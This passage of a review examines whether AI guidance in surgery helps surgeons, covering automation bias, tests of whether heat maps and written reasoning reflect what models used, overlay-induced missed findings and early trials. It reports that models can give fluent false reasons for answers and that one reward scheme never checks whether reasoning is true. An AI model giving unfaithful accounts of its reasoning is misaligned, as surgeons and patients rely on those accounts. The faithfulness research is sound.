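Real systems should also fail less often than those in the experiments, where between 12% and 30% of the advice was wrong. Since people check accurate systems less, rare errors could be harder to catch. But surgeons could still accept fewer errors in total. If 30% of suggestions are wrong and doctors follow 36% of those, they accept about 11 wrong suggestions per 100. If only 2% are wrong and surgeons follow 80% of those, they accept fewer than two. Whether that is safe enough depends on how serious those errors are.

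The radiologists in these experiments had a fixed set of images. A surgeon, however, can move the camera, wash away blood, shift the tissue or use a Doppler probe. If an outline slides off the structure when the camera moves, the surgeon learns something that a heat map of a single frame could not show. Such checks should weaken automation bias, if the surgeon has a reason to look and can do so safely.

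With live images, however, the AI's accuracy can depend on who captures them. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients by ultrasound with live help from AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and the operators' recommendations about biopsy did not improve. A surgeon's choice of camera angle could similarly cause the AI to draw a bad outline, and experiments with selected images can't reproduce that effect.

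The consequences of an error also differ, since a further test may correct a misread mammogram before treatment, but a surgeon can't undo a cut into the carotid. Higher stakes may encourage checking, as they seemed to in the maze studies. Surgeons can also work gradually, for example by thinning the bone and looking again before going deeper. But high stakes help only if the surgeon recognises the danger, and a surgeon may miss it when an outline makes a strip of artery look like safe bone.

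Two studies come closer to the conditions of an operation, though neither involved surgery. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe. According to the review of 51 studies, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The review also describes a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI readings of chest X-rays with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. Surgeons in a busy operating theatre may hardly look at a heat map, in which case it would neither help them catch errors nor mislead them.

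## Whether explanations from robotic-surgery models reflect what the model used

A surgeon who accepts or rejects a suggestion because of the evidence in its explanation is relying on that explanation to reflect what the model used. Researchers can't tell whether a heat map or written reason does this from how sensible it looks, but they can find out by experimenting on the model.

### How to test faithfulness

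The usual test is to hide the evidence given in the explanation and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.90 to the prediction that the surgeon is about to clip a duct, and the heat map highlights the duct. The tester blacks out the highlighted area and reruns the model, then separately does the same with an equally large area elsewhere, because any black patch can disturb a model trained on intact images. If the score falls to 0.30 with the duct hidden but only to 0.85 with the other area hidden, the heat map has identified something the output depended on. If the score falls to 0.80 both times, the heat map is no more informative than a randomly placed patch.

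The heat map may still be right if hiding the highlighted area doesn't change the output. The model may have used both the duct and the clip applier, either of which may be enough on its own. Testers can therefore also keep only the highlighted area and check whether the output stays the same.

Researchers test written reasons by altering the text and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) applies this test to medical vision-language models, which process images and text together. It also addresses the possibility that a model may follow whatever text it receives, in which case an altered reason can change the answer even if the model's own reasons normally have little effect.

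These tests don't measure whether a heat map matches what an expert would have highlighted. A heat map may highlight the duct that a surgeon would have looked at even though the model's output depended on the background. When a model uses the wrong evidence, a faithful heat map should highlight different areas than the surgeon would, and that difference warns the surgeon of the problem. A developer who trains heat maps to match experts may remove this warning without correcting the model.

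### SAIS and TWIX: highlights that match people's

Early work on explaining models of robotic surgery measured agreement with people. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presented SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' skill from video of robotic operations. Its ratings give surgeons feedback after the operation, not suggestions during it. Much of the work concerned the step in robotic prostate removal where the surgeon stitches the bladder to the urethra.

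Given one low-skill and one high-skill clip of a surgeon positioning the needle, SAIS ranked the two correctly about 85% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training videos, and 88% and 80% of the time at two other hospitals. For pushing the needle through tissue, the figures were 82% at the first hospital and 82% and 72% at the others.

SAIS rates a clip by giving each frame a weight, called attention, combining the frames into a summary, and calculating the rating from that summary. The highlights are the frames with the most attention. Kiyasseh and colleagues inspected examples that SAIS had correctly rated as low skill. In one, the highlighted frames showed both robotic arms holding the needle, a sign that the surgeon was adjusting the grip. This is encouraging, but examples of correct ratings can't show which frames SAIS highlights when its rating is wrong.

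For a different task, recognising surgical gestures, the team tested whether SAIS used a specific shortcut, associating a gesture with the anatomy around it. The test did not rely on highlights. SAIS's predictions of a hooking gesture were correct about 75% of the time on both the left and the right side of the prostate, which is evidence against that shortcut.

A companion paper by Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, compared the model's highlights with those of two trained raters, who marked the parts of each low-skill clip that showed the fault. For needle handling, low skill meant grasping the needle three or more times. The raters marked about 30% of a typical clip.

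The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 1, with higher scores for highlights that covered the marked frames and few others. Random highlights would score about 0.3, since about 30% of the frames were marked. At the hospital where it was trained, SAIS scored 0.49 for needle handling and 0.43 for needle driving, which is better than chance but far from full agreement.

To improve this, the team developed TWIX ("training with explanations"). They added a small classifier that takes SAIS's internal description of each frame and predicts whether the raters marked it. They trained SAIS and the classifier together, so mistakes in predicting the marks also changed how SAIS processed the video. After training, the classifier's predictions could serve as highlights in place of attention.

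| Agreement with raters, needle handling | Attention before TWIX | Attention after TWIX | TWIX classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

TWIX barely improved the highlights for needle driving. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest this is because needle driving varies too much for marks on one clip to help with another.

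They also found that the highlights were less reliable for some groups of surgeons. In California, agreement was about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. In Germany there was no difference, and in Houston the highlights were better for larger prostates (0.63 against 0.58). When medical students practised with the robot on a gel model, the highlights were less reliable for men than for women. TWIX raised agreement for the prostate-size group with lower agreement at all three hospitals. In California, for example, it rose from 0.50 to 0.60. A hospital can't assume it will see the same pattern as another, and it is unclear whether gaps of this size harm trainees.

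Better agreement doesn't mean the highlights better reflect what the model used. The TWIX classifier and the skill rating are two outputs of the same system, and the classifier learns to predict what people marked. It could predict those marks perfectly even if the rating depended on other frames. Attention is closer to how the rating is calculated, and its agreement with the raters improved less.

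The joint training also made most of the ratings slightly more accurate, which fits the idea that SAIS had learned to use better evidence but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to cut the extra grasps from a low-skill clip and see whether the rating rises. Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that they counted highlights as reliable only when they matched the ones people made, and that this overlooks highlights that might reveal signs of good or bad technique that experts had not noticed.

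### Right answers from the wrong part of the image

*SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined both where models' attention fell and whether it mattered. It tested six vision-language models, three trained on general images from the web and three on surgical videos. The test images come from gallbladder removals with conventional keyhole instruments, although the paper describes them as robotic-assisted. *Remembering to Reason* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger collection behind one of the two image sets as laparoscopic (keyhole surgery in the abdomen).

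The surgical models were generally better at naming instruments. One of them, PeskaVLP, reached an F1 score of 0.74 for the hook, a tool for cutting tissue. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses instruments or reports ones that aren't there. When PeskaVLP correctly identified a hook, only 6.6% of the area with the most attention lay on the hook. BLIP, a general model, named instruments less well, but its attention fell on them more often. When it correctly identified a grasper, 32.1% of the area with the most attention lay on instruments.

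These percentages are hard to interpret alone because they depend on the size of the instrument. If a hook filled 5% of the picture and the main area of attention filled 20%, perfect attention would score only 25%, and random attention would score 5%. Comparing models on the same images is more informative, and suggests that surgical training improved the answers without directing attention to the instruments. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the training videos are partly responsible, because the narration describes whole clips rather than single frames. A model can therefore learn to associate an instrument with the organs usually in view.

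They then ran the hiding test on another surgical model, SurgVLP, which had to name an instrument, its action and its target, such as scissors cutting tissue. They took frames where the correct combination was among the model's five highest-scoring answers, blacked out the regions with the most attention and ran the model again. The correct combination dropped out of the top five in 28.2% of the frames and stayed in the other 71.8%, though its score fell on average.

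The hidden regions therefore had some influence, but in most frames the model kept the right answer in its top five without them. Because the top five is a lenient standard, the test could have missed smaller changes. The 28.2% would also be easier to interpret if it were compared with the result of hiding random regions of the same size.

Two of the published examples show why a sensible-looking heat map can be worse than a strange one. In the first, the heat map highlighted a region unrelated to the instrument, but the model no longer gave the right answer when that region was hidden. The heat map was faithful, and it would have given a surgeon good reason to distrust the model. In the second, the highlighted region covered the instrument, but the model still gave the right answer when the instrument was completely hidden. That heat map would have reassured a surgeon, although the model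 could evidently get the answer from something else.

### Does the model need the image at all?

A model can also get an answer from the wording of the question. In "What action is the bipolar performing?", the bipolar is a forceps that seals tissue with electric current, so "coagulating" is a good guess even without the image. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, tested for this with 1,933 images from keyhole gallbladder operations, which again were not robotic. They paired ordinary questions with versions that had the same image and correct answer but didn't name the instrument, action or tissue. These versions might instead refer to the tool inside a red box or the one in the surgeon's right hand.

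All five models were trained only on the ordinary questions, and they scored 3.7 to 8.0 percentage points lower on the reworded ones. Scores dropped most on questions about actions and their targets. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording.

Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the image and keeping the ordinary question. On questions about actions, one model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. With the image but without the instrument's name, it scored only 29.7, so the name raised its score far more than the image did. The image mattered more for questions about where one structure lay relative to another, but the model scored only about 20 on those even with the image.

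A heat map would not reveal this problem, because it shows which parts of the image mattered relative to each other and can look just as vivid when the image as a whole hardly mattered. This would be a particular concern for an assistant that answers a surgeon's questions at the console. A surgeon who asks "Am I holding the cystic duct?" has already put the expected answer in the question. If the surgeon is wrong, a model that relies on wording could still answer yes and highlight the tube in the surgeon's grasper as evidence.

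In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test that requires models to use surgical video. They took questions from narrated videos of robotic and keyhole operations and discarded those that language models could answer without the video. Surgeons checked the remaining 340. Several of the team work at Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot.

| Accuracy | With video | Without video |
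|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 64.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 31.8% |
| SUREON-VLM, the team's own model | 48.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Random choice | 14.6% | 14.6% |

All three models used the video, since their accuracy was 20 to 29 percentage points higher with it. But even after the filtering, Gemini answered nearly a third of the questions correctly without seeing any of the video, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

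Some questions asked why the surgeon had performed an action, which is similar to what a written explanation has to tell the reader. On these questions, GPT-5.1 scored 27 points higher with the video than without it, while Gemini scored slightly lower with it. Surgeons answered only 35.1% correctly, so people may not be able to judge such explanations reliably either.

Perez and colleagues trained their model on questions with less revealing answer options, then removed the questions that models could answer without the video. The model's gain from the video rose from 8.7 to 29.1 points, with a final training set less than half the original size. Developers can therefore reduce a model's reliance on wording by changing its training data, provided they measure that reliance.

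### Models that write out their reasoning

Surg-R1, which Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Surg-R1*, writes several steps of reasoning before each answer. It first describes the instruments and tissue it has identified, then what the instruments are doing, and finally what this implies about the stage of the operation. Jiang and colleagues trained it in four stages:

1. The model learned to label about 2.8 million surgical images, without giving reasons.
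2. It learned to imitate about 42,000 examples of reasoning by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had the correct answers, but its instructions were to work forwards from the image and not backwards from the answer.
3. The model practised on questions with known answers, and the training strengthened the responses that earned the highest rewards.
4. The model produced more reasoning, and the team kept it for further training whenever the final answer was right. If the model failed a question three times, a commercial model supplied the reasoning. The collection grew to about 320,000 examples.

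The reward in the third stage was a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × (correct format) + *w*₂ × (correct answer) + *w*₃ × (reasoning includes "Level 1")

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and the team dropped the last term after early training. No term depends on whether the reasoning is true. If two responses correctly state that the surgeon is pulling the needle out, they earn the same reward even if one describes a taut thread visible in the image and the other describes a second instrument that isn't there. The fourth stage has the same weakness, because a false description passes if the answer after it is right.

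Models are known to give false reasons for right answers. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a study of vision-language models in general, found that correct answers aren't always based on the image and that models can describe an image accurately but still answer wrongly. In medical imaging, *S-Chain* (2025) reports that models trained on written reasoning often named the anatomy but gave little attention to the coordinates that showed where it was.

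Surg-R1 is much more accurate than the general models it was compared with. On keyhole gallbladder operations, it identified the stage of the operation 80.9% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. It named the right combination of instrument, action and target 51.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for GPT-5.1. On video of robotic prostate removal, it recognised the suturing action 48.1% of the time, 16.6 percentage points better than a model trained on surgery. It still got more than half of the robotic suturing actions wrong, and it could give fluent reasons for any of those wrong answers.

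Jiang and colleagues argue that reasoning makes Surg-R1 check for physical evidence, such as tension in the tissue, before it names an action. The model's higher accuracy is consistent with this, but its four stages of surgical training could also have improved the answers without making them depend on the reasons. Surg-R1 writes its reasons first, so they may or may not influence the answer. Researchers could test this by changing "thread under tension" to "thread slack" in the reasons and seeing whether the answer changes from pulling the needle out to pushing it in.

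In one robotic-surgery example, Surg-R1 correctly answered that the surgeon was pulling the needle out, and explained that the needle had partly emerged and the thread was taut. A surgeon can check both reasons on the screen, whether or not they influenced the answer. In this respect, they are more useful than a heat map. But a model can also give a true description with a wrong answer, and in chest X-rays this combination made doctors more likely to accept the mistake.

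No result yet shows how Surg-R1's reasons affect surgeons when its answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues say surgeons need to formally validate the reasons before anyone uses the model in operations. They also say that writing the reasons makes the model slower than those that answer directly, and that it needs to be faster for live use.

A surgeon could take longer to read a model's reasoning than the model takes to write it. As a rough estimate, a model producing 75 words a second would write 150 words of reasoning in two seconds, but a surgeon reading four words a second would need almost 40 seconds to read them.

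Zhang and colleagues' system, MemSurg, keeps a written record of what happened in earlier frames of the operation and gives the model the relevant entries with each question. They tested it on robotic prostate removal and two other kinds of surgery. They call the answers "evidence-grounded" because the model receives these records. The term does not mean they have shown that each answer depends on them.

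Adding the records to an existing surgical model, without retraining it, raised accuracy by 7.04 percentage points. So the records influence the answers overall, but a surgeon looking at one answer can't tell whether a particular entry affected it. Removing the entries one at a time would show which ones did. MemSurg currently works only on recordings, because it needs the whole video to scale its measurements of movement.

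### Instructions that drive the robot

Words can be more closely connected to a robot's actions if its movements depend on them. The Johns Hopkins robot that completed the 17 gallbladder tasks outside the body, described in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), works this way. One model plans and writes instructions, and a second turns them into movements of a da Vinci robot.

The planner processes the five latest camera frames every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news article about the experiment. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". It also decides whether the correction is needed. If so, the movement model receives the correction; otherwise, it receives the task instruction. The movement model combines whichever it receives with the camera images to generate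 about two seconds of motion.

The instruction is therefore a faithful record of the command that the movement model received. A person can replace it with a spoken correction, which should change the robot's movement. If a language model instead described a movement the robot had already chosen, editing the description would not change the movement. The instruction and the description could look identical on the surgeon's screen, so the manufacturer would have to tell the surgeon which one was shown.

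But even an instruction that drives the motion doesn't explain why the planner chose it. "Place second clip on left tube" gives no evidence that the left tube is the correct one to clip. If the planner has confused two tubes, only a surgeon who already knows which tube is which can spot the mistake from the instruction.

The robot may also fail to do what the instruction describes. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier moving toward both tubes before the planner corrects it to clip only one. Until that correction, a surgeon who read the instruction without watching the instrument could have missed the error.

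On test data, the planner chose the right task instruction 97% of the time and correctly decided whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. The robot still completed all eight operations, probably in part because the planner had another chance to correct the movement three seconds later, though a second chance is less useful after a cut. Because the robot worked without human intervention, the experiment couldn't show whether a surgeon would notice a wrong instruction in time to stop it.

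*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes a similar division for robots that carry out short tasks under a surgeon's supervision. One model would reason about the scene and set a goal for the movement, and a second would carry out the movement. The goal would drive the motion, but the first model's stated reasoning might still not reflect how it chose that goal.

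One proposal would save surgeons reading time by showing the detailed reasoning only when the model's confidence is low or the surgeon asks for it. But this would hide the reasoning behind confident mistakes unless the surgeon was already suspicious. On robotic video, one model's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying its failed instrument outlines, so a system that relied on a similar signal would often show the reasoning for the wrong cases.

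## AI guidance in simulated and real operations

During an operation, the surgeon has to judge an AI-drawn outline while the tissue under it moves. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) describe how pulling on tissue shifts structures relative to one another, dissection keeps exposing new ones, and blood, smoke, fat or instruments cover parts of the view. Most AI systems have only flat video to work from. The surgeon can also feel the tissue, although most surgical robots transmit little sense of touch.

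Computing delays also put outlines in the wrong place when tissue is moving. One landmark detector in the review takes 0.179 seconds per image. If the tissue moves across the view at 10 millimetres a second, an outline that was perfect when the software received the frame is almost two millimetres behind when it appears. The error is much smaller with faster models.

A radiologist can switch off a heat map with a click, but a surgeon holding two instruments needs a pedal, a voice command or an assistant to do the same. At a robot console, the surgeon already uses foot pedals to control the camera and the electric cutting tools, so another pedal adds to what the surgeon has to manage.

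Cosma and colleagues point out that even an accurate warning can be useless if it appears after the dangerous movement has begun, and that permanent colouring clutters the view.

A surgeon's quick approval of an overlay is also weak evidence that the overlay is right. In one early gallbladder study in the review, two expert surgeons considered the displayed landmarks valid in 22 of 23 videos. But the model's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds and places a structure, was 0.32 for the common bile duct and 0.07 for the cystic duct, which the surgeon has to cut.

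### Overlays and missed findings

Surgeons studied how overlays affect attention before AI could draw them. The early overlays came from scans, and the concern was inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four such experiments.

In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary picture, and 15 saw it with the contours of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves drawn on it. The researchers had left a screw in view and draped an optic nerve into the sinus without telling the participants. The group with the overlay reached the target more accurately, but only one of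 them noticed either hazard, compared with 12 in the group without it.

The table shows how many people in each experiment noticed one of the unexpected objects.

| Experiment and object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013: screw | 41% (7 of 17) | – | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Dixon, 2014: screw | – | 60% (15 of 25) | 32% (8 of 25) |
| Marcus, 2015: surgical clip | 90% (9 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) | 33% (10 of 30) |
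| Hughes-Hallett, 2015: swab | 29% (7 of 24) | – | 24% (12 of 49) |

The 2014 experiment suggests that moving the guidance to a second screen helps. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review, proposes a similar remedy because overlays can distract people from important events even when perfectly aligned. But in the Marcus experiment, students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope missed the clip about as often with guidance on a separate screen as with an overlay. This implies that having guidance to follow was enough to narrow their attention.

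Looking away can also slow people down. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* cites simulated keyhole tasks in which distraction made participants 30% to 40% slower.

The Hughes-Hallett experiment was the only one of the four linked to robotic surgery. Surgeons and residents watched video of a robot-assisted partial kidney removal, with or without an overlay, but did not operate. The overlay made no clear difference to what they noticed, though with groups this small it could still have reduced noticing by about 25 percentage points. Workload mattered much more. Of the people who only watched, 47% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 8% of those who also had to count instrument movements. The researchers suspect that the overlays in earlier experiments did harm partly because people also had to manage the tracking equipment.

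Hults and colleagues note that three of the experiments used two unexpected objects, and that someone who has spotted the first may start looking for more. The groups were also small. Still, the 2013 result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests a risk in showing surgeons explanations. A certainty map might help the surgeon judge the outline, but it also gives the surgeon more to look at in the same place. A hazard elsewhere in the picture could then become easier to miss, even if every outline is right and the surgeon uses the map as intended.

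### The pituitary simulator trial

A London group tested live AI guidance with certainty information in *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, a June 2026 preprint. The surgery was simulated and not robotic. In the first phase, surgeons thought aloud while using the system on a realistic model. The developers then refined the display, including the pedal-controlled overlays and the measures of the AI's confidence.

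In the second phase, 19 neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees, each removed a simulated tumour with the AI and without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Because each surgeon worked both ways, differences in skill between surgeons could not explain the result, and the random order should roughly balance the effect of practice.

| Mean score | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
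| Technical skill (OSATS), all 19 | 17.32 | 19.79 | .027 |
| Technical skill, 15 trainees | 16.60 | 19.20 | – |
| Workload (SURG-TLX), all 19 | 22.26 | 26.42 | .014 |

OSATS is a standard scale for rating surgical skill, and SURG-TLX is a questionnaire on which surgeons rate the demands of a task. Skill improved by about 0.6 standard deviations, a respectable effect.

The researchers attribute the gain to the trainees and describe the experts' performance as high and stable, but the published averages don't support such a sharp division. All 19 participants averaged 17.32 without the AI and 19.79 with it, while the 15 trainees averaged 16.60 and 19.20. The four experts must therefore have averaged 20.0 without the AI and 22.0 with it, a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for the trainees. Four people are too few to show whether experts benefit.

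Workload rose by about 19%. Surgeons had to work a pedal, compare an outline with the anatomy and interpret a confidence measure, and the trial can't show which of these was responsible. The increase may even be a good sign, because checking an outline takes more effort than accepting it. But if the extra load resembles counting instruments, surgeons may notice less at the edge of the picture. Comparing how many unexpected objects surgeons miss with and without the AI would help to distinguish these possibilities.

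Skill scores reveal little about over-reliance, because a surgeon who handles tissue gently and works efficiently can score well while following an outline that is two millimetres out. The researchers also compared the whole system with no system, so any effect of the confidence measures cannot be separated from the effect of the outlines. They leave over-reliance and trust calibration for later studies.

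### The first patients

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery, part of University College London Hospitals (UCLH), used a system from the same research programme on a patient. Rhys Hibbert, 48, had an 11-millimetre pituitary tumour and worsening vision, according to TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026). UCLH announced the operation in August as the first brain surgery with live AI assistance. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that his sight improved.

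The headline overstates the AI's role. In a statement republished by Human Progress, University College London (UCL) describes the AI as helping the surgical team "make more precise decisions". But *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, the preprint on the first patients, describes an "educational adjunct" shown on a second monitor, leaving the surgeon's main view unchanged. Surgeons routinely remove such tumours without AI, and removing the tumour is what relieved the pressure on the optic nerves. No one knows whether the operation would have gone differently with the second monitor off.

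The researchers enrolled six patients. The system worked in four operations and failed before surgery in the other two because of a fault when it restarted. Between cases, the team enlarged the training set and added structures, including the carotid arteries. Observers in the theatre and reviewers of the recordings found no significant distraction of the surgeon and no AI-related complications.

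Four operations can exclude only very frequent harm. If no complication occurs in *n* operations, the highest true rate that remains compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no harm is seen in four operations, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is 53%, and after 100 such operations it is still 3%. Rarer harm may show up only in reports from routine use, as with the TruDi navigation system.

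In September 2026, the Pituitary Foundation, a patients' charity, published an account co-written by the operating surgeon, Hani Marcus. It mentions six operations in which the system worked, so the team had perhaps treated more patients by then. The display stays off until the surgeon turns it on with a pedal, and it shows the model's confidence along with the outline. Marcus took part in the 2015 experiments on missed findings, which may have influenced this cautious design. According to the account, the team has no evidence yet of fewer complications, and hormone results and hospital stays were broadly similar to those of earlier patients.

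The risk of over-reliance depends partly on who sees the AI's output. According to its registry entry, a University College London trial with a target of 30 patients puts the output on separate screens for junior doctors and nurses, to help them follow the operation. A wrong outline would then affect the patient only if someone mentioned it to the lead surgeon or the surgeon looked at those screens. This is a sensible way to start, but a good safety record with this setup would be weak evidence that an overlay on the lead surgeon's own view is safe.

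In June 2026, surgeons at St Mark's, a specialist bowel hospital in London, operated with an AI tool that colours anatomy on a screen in real time, according to The Independent's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026). The tool works with both robotic and keyhole surgery.

### Recognising real injuries with EUREKA

Recordings of operations in which an injury occurred let researchers study, without risk to patients, whether an overlay would have helped. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, using EUREKA, a commercial Japanese system that colours chosen structures on surgical video. The recordings were of keyhole bowel operations done without a robot.

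The researchers randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five clips with or without EUREKA's colours. Two clips showed an injury to a ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder. One showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed similar scenes with no injury. In at least two of the three injury cases, the operating surgeons had not noticed the injury at the time. Participants watched each clip once, at normal speed, and stopped it when they thought something had gone wrong. The movements that caused the injuries lasted 10, 18 and 10 seconds.

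| | With EUREKA | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury in a routine case: recognised | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| – while it was happening | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter injury in a difficult case: recognised | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| – while it was happening | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Pancreas injury: recognised | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| – while it was happening | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| No injury, near the ureter: correctly reported none | 88.0% | 90.7% |
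| No injury, near the pancreas: correctly reported none | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The overlay roughly doubled recognition of each ureter injury, without a detectable increase in false alarms. This is good evidence that a plain overlay can help surgeons notice harm. It is much less clear that the overlay would prevent harm, since about four in five surgeons who had it still missed each ureter injury as it happened. Many recognised the injury only afterwards, when urine had leaked or the ureter's coloured course no longer seemed consistent with the plane of dissection.

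Colour drawing attention to the coloured structure could explain both this benefit and the seemingly contradictory result of the 2013 experiment, in which an overlay made surgeons miss things. In the EUREKA clips, the surgeon was injuring the coloured structure, whereas the screw in Dixon's experiment lay outside the contours. An overlay may therefore help surgeons notice the hazards its developers chose to mark but make them more likely to miss others. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether surgeons understood the anatomy better or merely looked where the colour was. Their study had no comparison group that saw a hand-made drawing or a visual cue without anatomical meaning.

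On the pancreas clip, surgeons who held Japan's certificate for advanced keyhole skill recognised the injury less often with EUREKA (19 of 27, 70.4%) than without it (22 of 26, 84.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it would have disappeared if four more surgeons in the EUREKA group had recognised the injury. Among surgeons without the certificate, recognition rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with EUREKA. A test of whether the overlay's effect differed between certified and uncertified surgeons gave p = .035, but the researchers ran that test on three clips without correcting for multiple comparisons.

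Ryu and colleagues suggest that the colours might occasionally distract experienced surgeons or disturb how they search a picture. Developers should test this possibility before assuming that an overlay does experts no harm. On both ureter clips, however, the certified surgeons did slightly better with the overlay.

EUREKA gave no certainty score and no reasons. Participants were told only that the colour showed what the AI had recognised. The researchers know of no published measurement of the ureter model's pixel-level accuracy. A related model for hysterectomies had a Dice score of about 0.51, and an earlier version of the pancreas model, developed on robot-assisted stomach operations, scored 0.61. In the routine case, the colour covered part of the ureter but not the burnt segment. A surgeon who assumed the colour marked the whole ureter would have had reason to think the burn was harmless.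 Perhaps some of the 45 who missed that injury with EUREKA made this mistake, but the researchers did not ask.

One of the researchers works for Anaut, which makes EUREKA, and Ryu has previously received research funding from the company. Anaut did not fund this study or carry out its statistical analysis.

### Coloured zones and named criteria in gallbladder surgery

Gallbladder removal allows a better comparison between guidance surgeons can check and guidance they must take on trust. The surgeon must cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, but not the main duct itself. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. According to an analysis cited by Cosma and colleagues, a visual illusion was the main cause of 97% of 252 injuries. The surgeons were usually confident and technically skilled, but had misidentified the duct.

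To avoid this, surgeons aim for the "critical view of safety" before they cut. It has three criteria: the surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct; only two structures, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, enter the gallbladder; and the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver.

University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group, is testing two AI models together in a registered trial (NCT07186803). *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes GoNoGoNet as overlaying green on zones where dissection is safe and red on zones where it is not, and DeepCVS as giving text feedback on the three criteria.

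GoNoGoNet's colours come without reasons, so a surgeon can check a green patch only by working out independently whether the tissue is safe, which is the original task. DeepCVS divides its output into claims that a surgeon can check by looking. If the text indicates that only two structures enter the gallbladder, the surgeon can count them. This is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verifiability. But counting doesn't remove the illusion, because a surgeon who has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct may count two structures and agree with a model that has made the same mistake.

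Both models make plenty of errors. Tested on new cases, GoNoGoNet coloured only 52% of the area that experts considered safe, and its F1 score for those zones was 0.58. F1 combines that share (the recall, *R*) with the share of the coloured area that is correct (the precision, *P*), so

*P* = F1 × *R* ÷ (2*R* − F1) = 0.58 × 0.52 ÷ (1.04 − 0.58) ≈ 0.66

By this estimate, about a third of the green area lay outside the experts' safe zone. Some of that third was probably harmless tissue that the experts had left unclassified. The model was still 92% accurate overall, mostly because background is easy to recognise.

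When researchers ran GoNoGoNet on old recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without, the injury cases contained more contact between instruments and tissue outside the green zone. This means the zones capture something about safe technique, but some of the movements that caused injuries were inside the green zone. Cosma and colleagues advise designers to avoid "green-light language" that could seem to authorise a cut, and marking tissue in green is likely to give the same impression.

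DeepCVS had a balanced accuracy of 71.4% across the criteria, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors on the three criteria were independent and equally common, it would get all three right only about 36% of the time. Surgeons who accepted the text as correct would often be misled, but they might benefit even from a wrong answer if they used the text as a list of things to look at.

The Toronto trial involves keyhole surgery without a robot. University Health Network plans to randomise 10 surgeons or fellows, who will each do five operations, all with both models or all without either. The main outcome is whether a recording shows the full critical view, as judged by expert surgeons who don't know which group it belongs to. They will also measure how much of the dissection stayed above the "line of safety", an imaginary line that surgeons stay above to avoid the main bile duct. A researcher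 will take notes in theatre, the surgeons who had the AI will fill in a questionnaire, and the team will review patients' records for 30 days.

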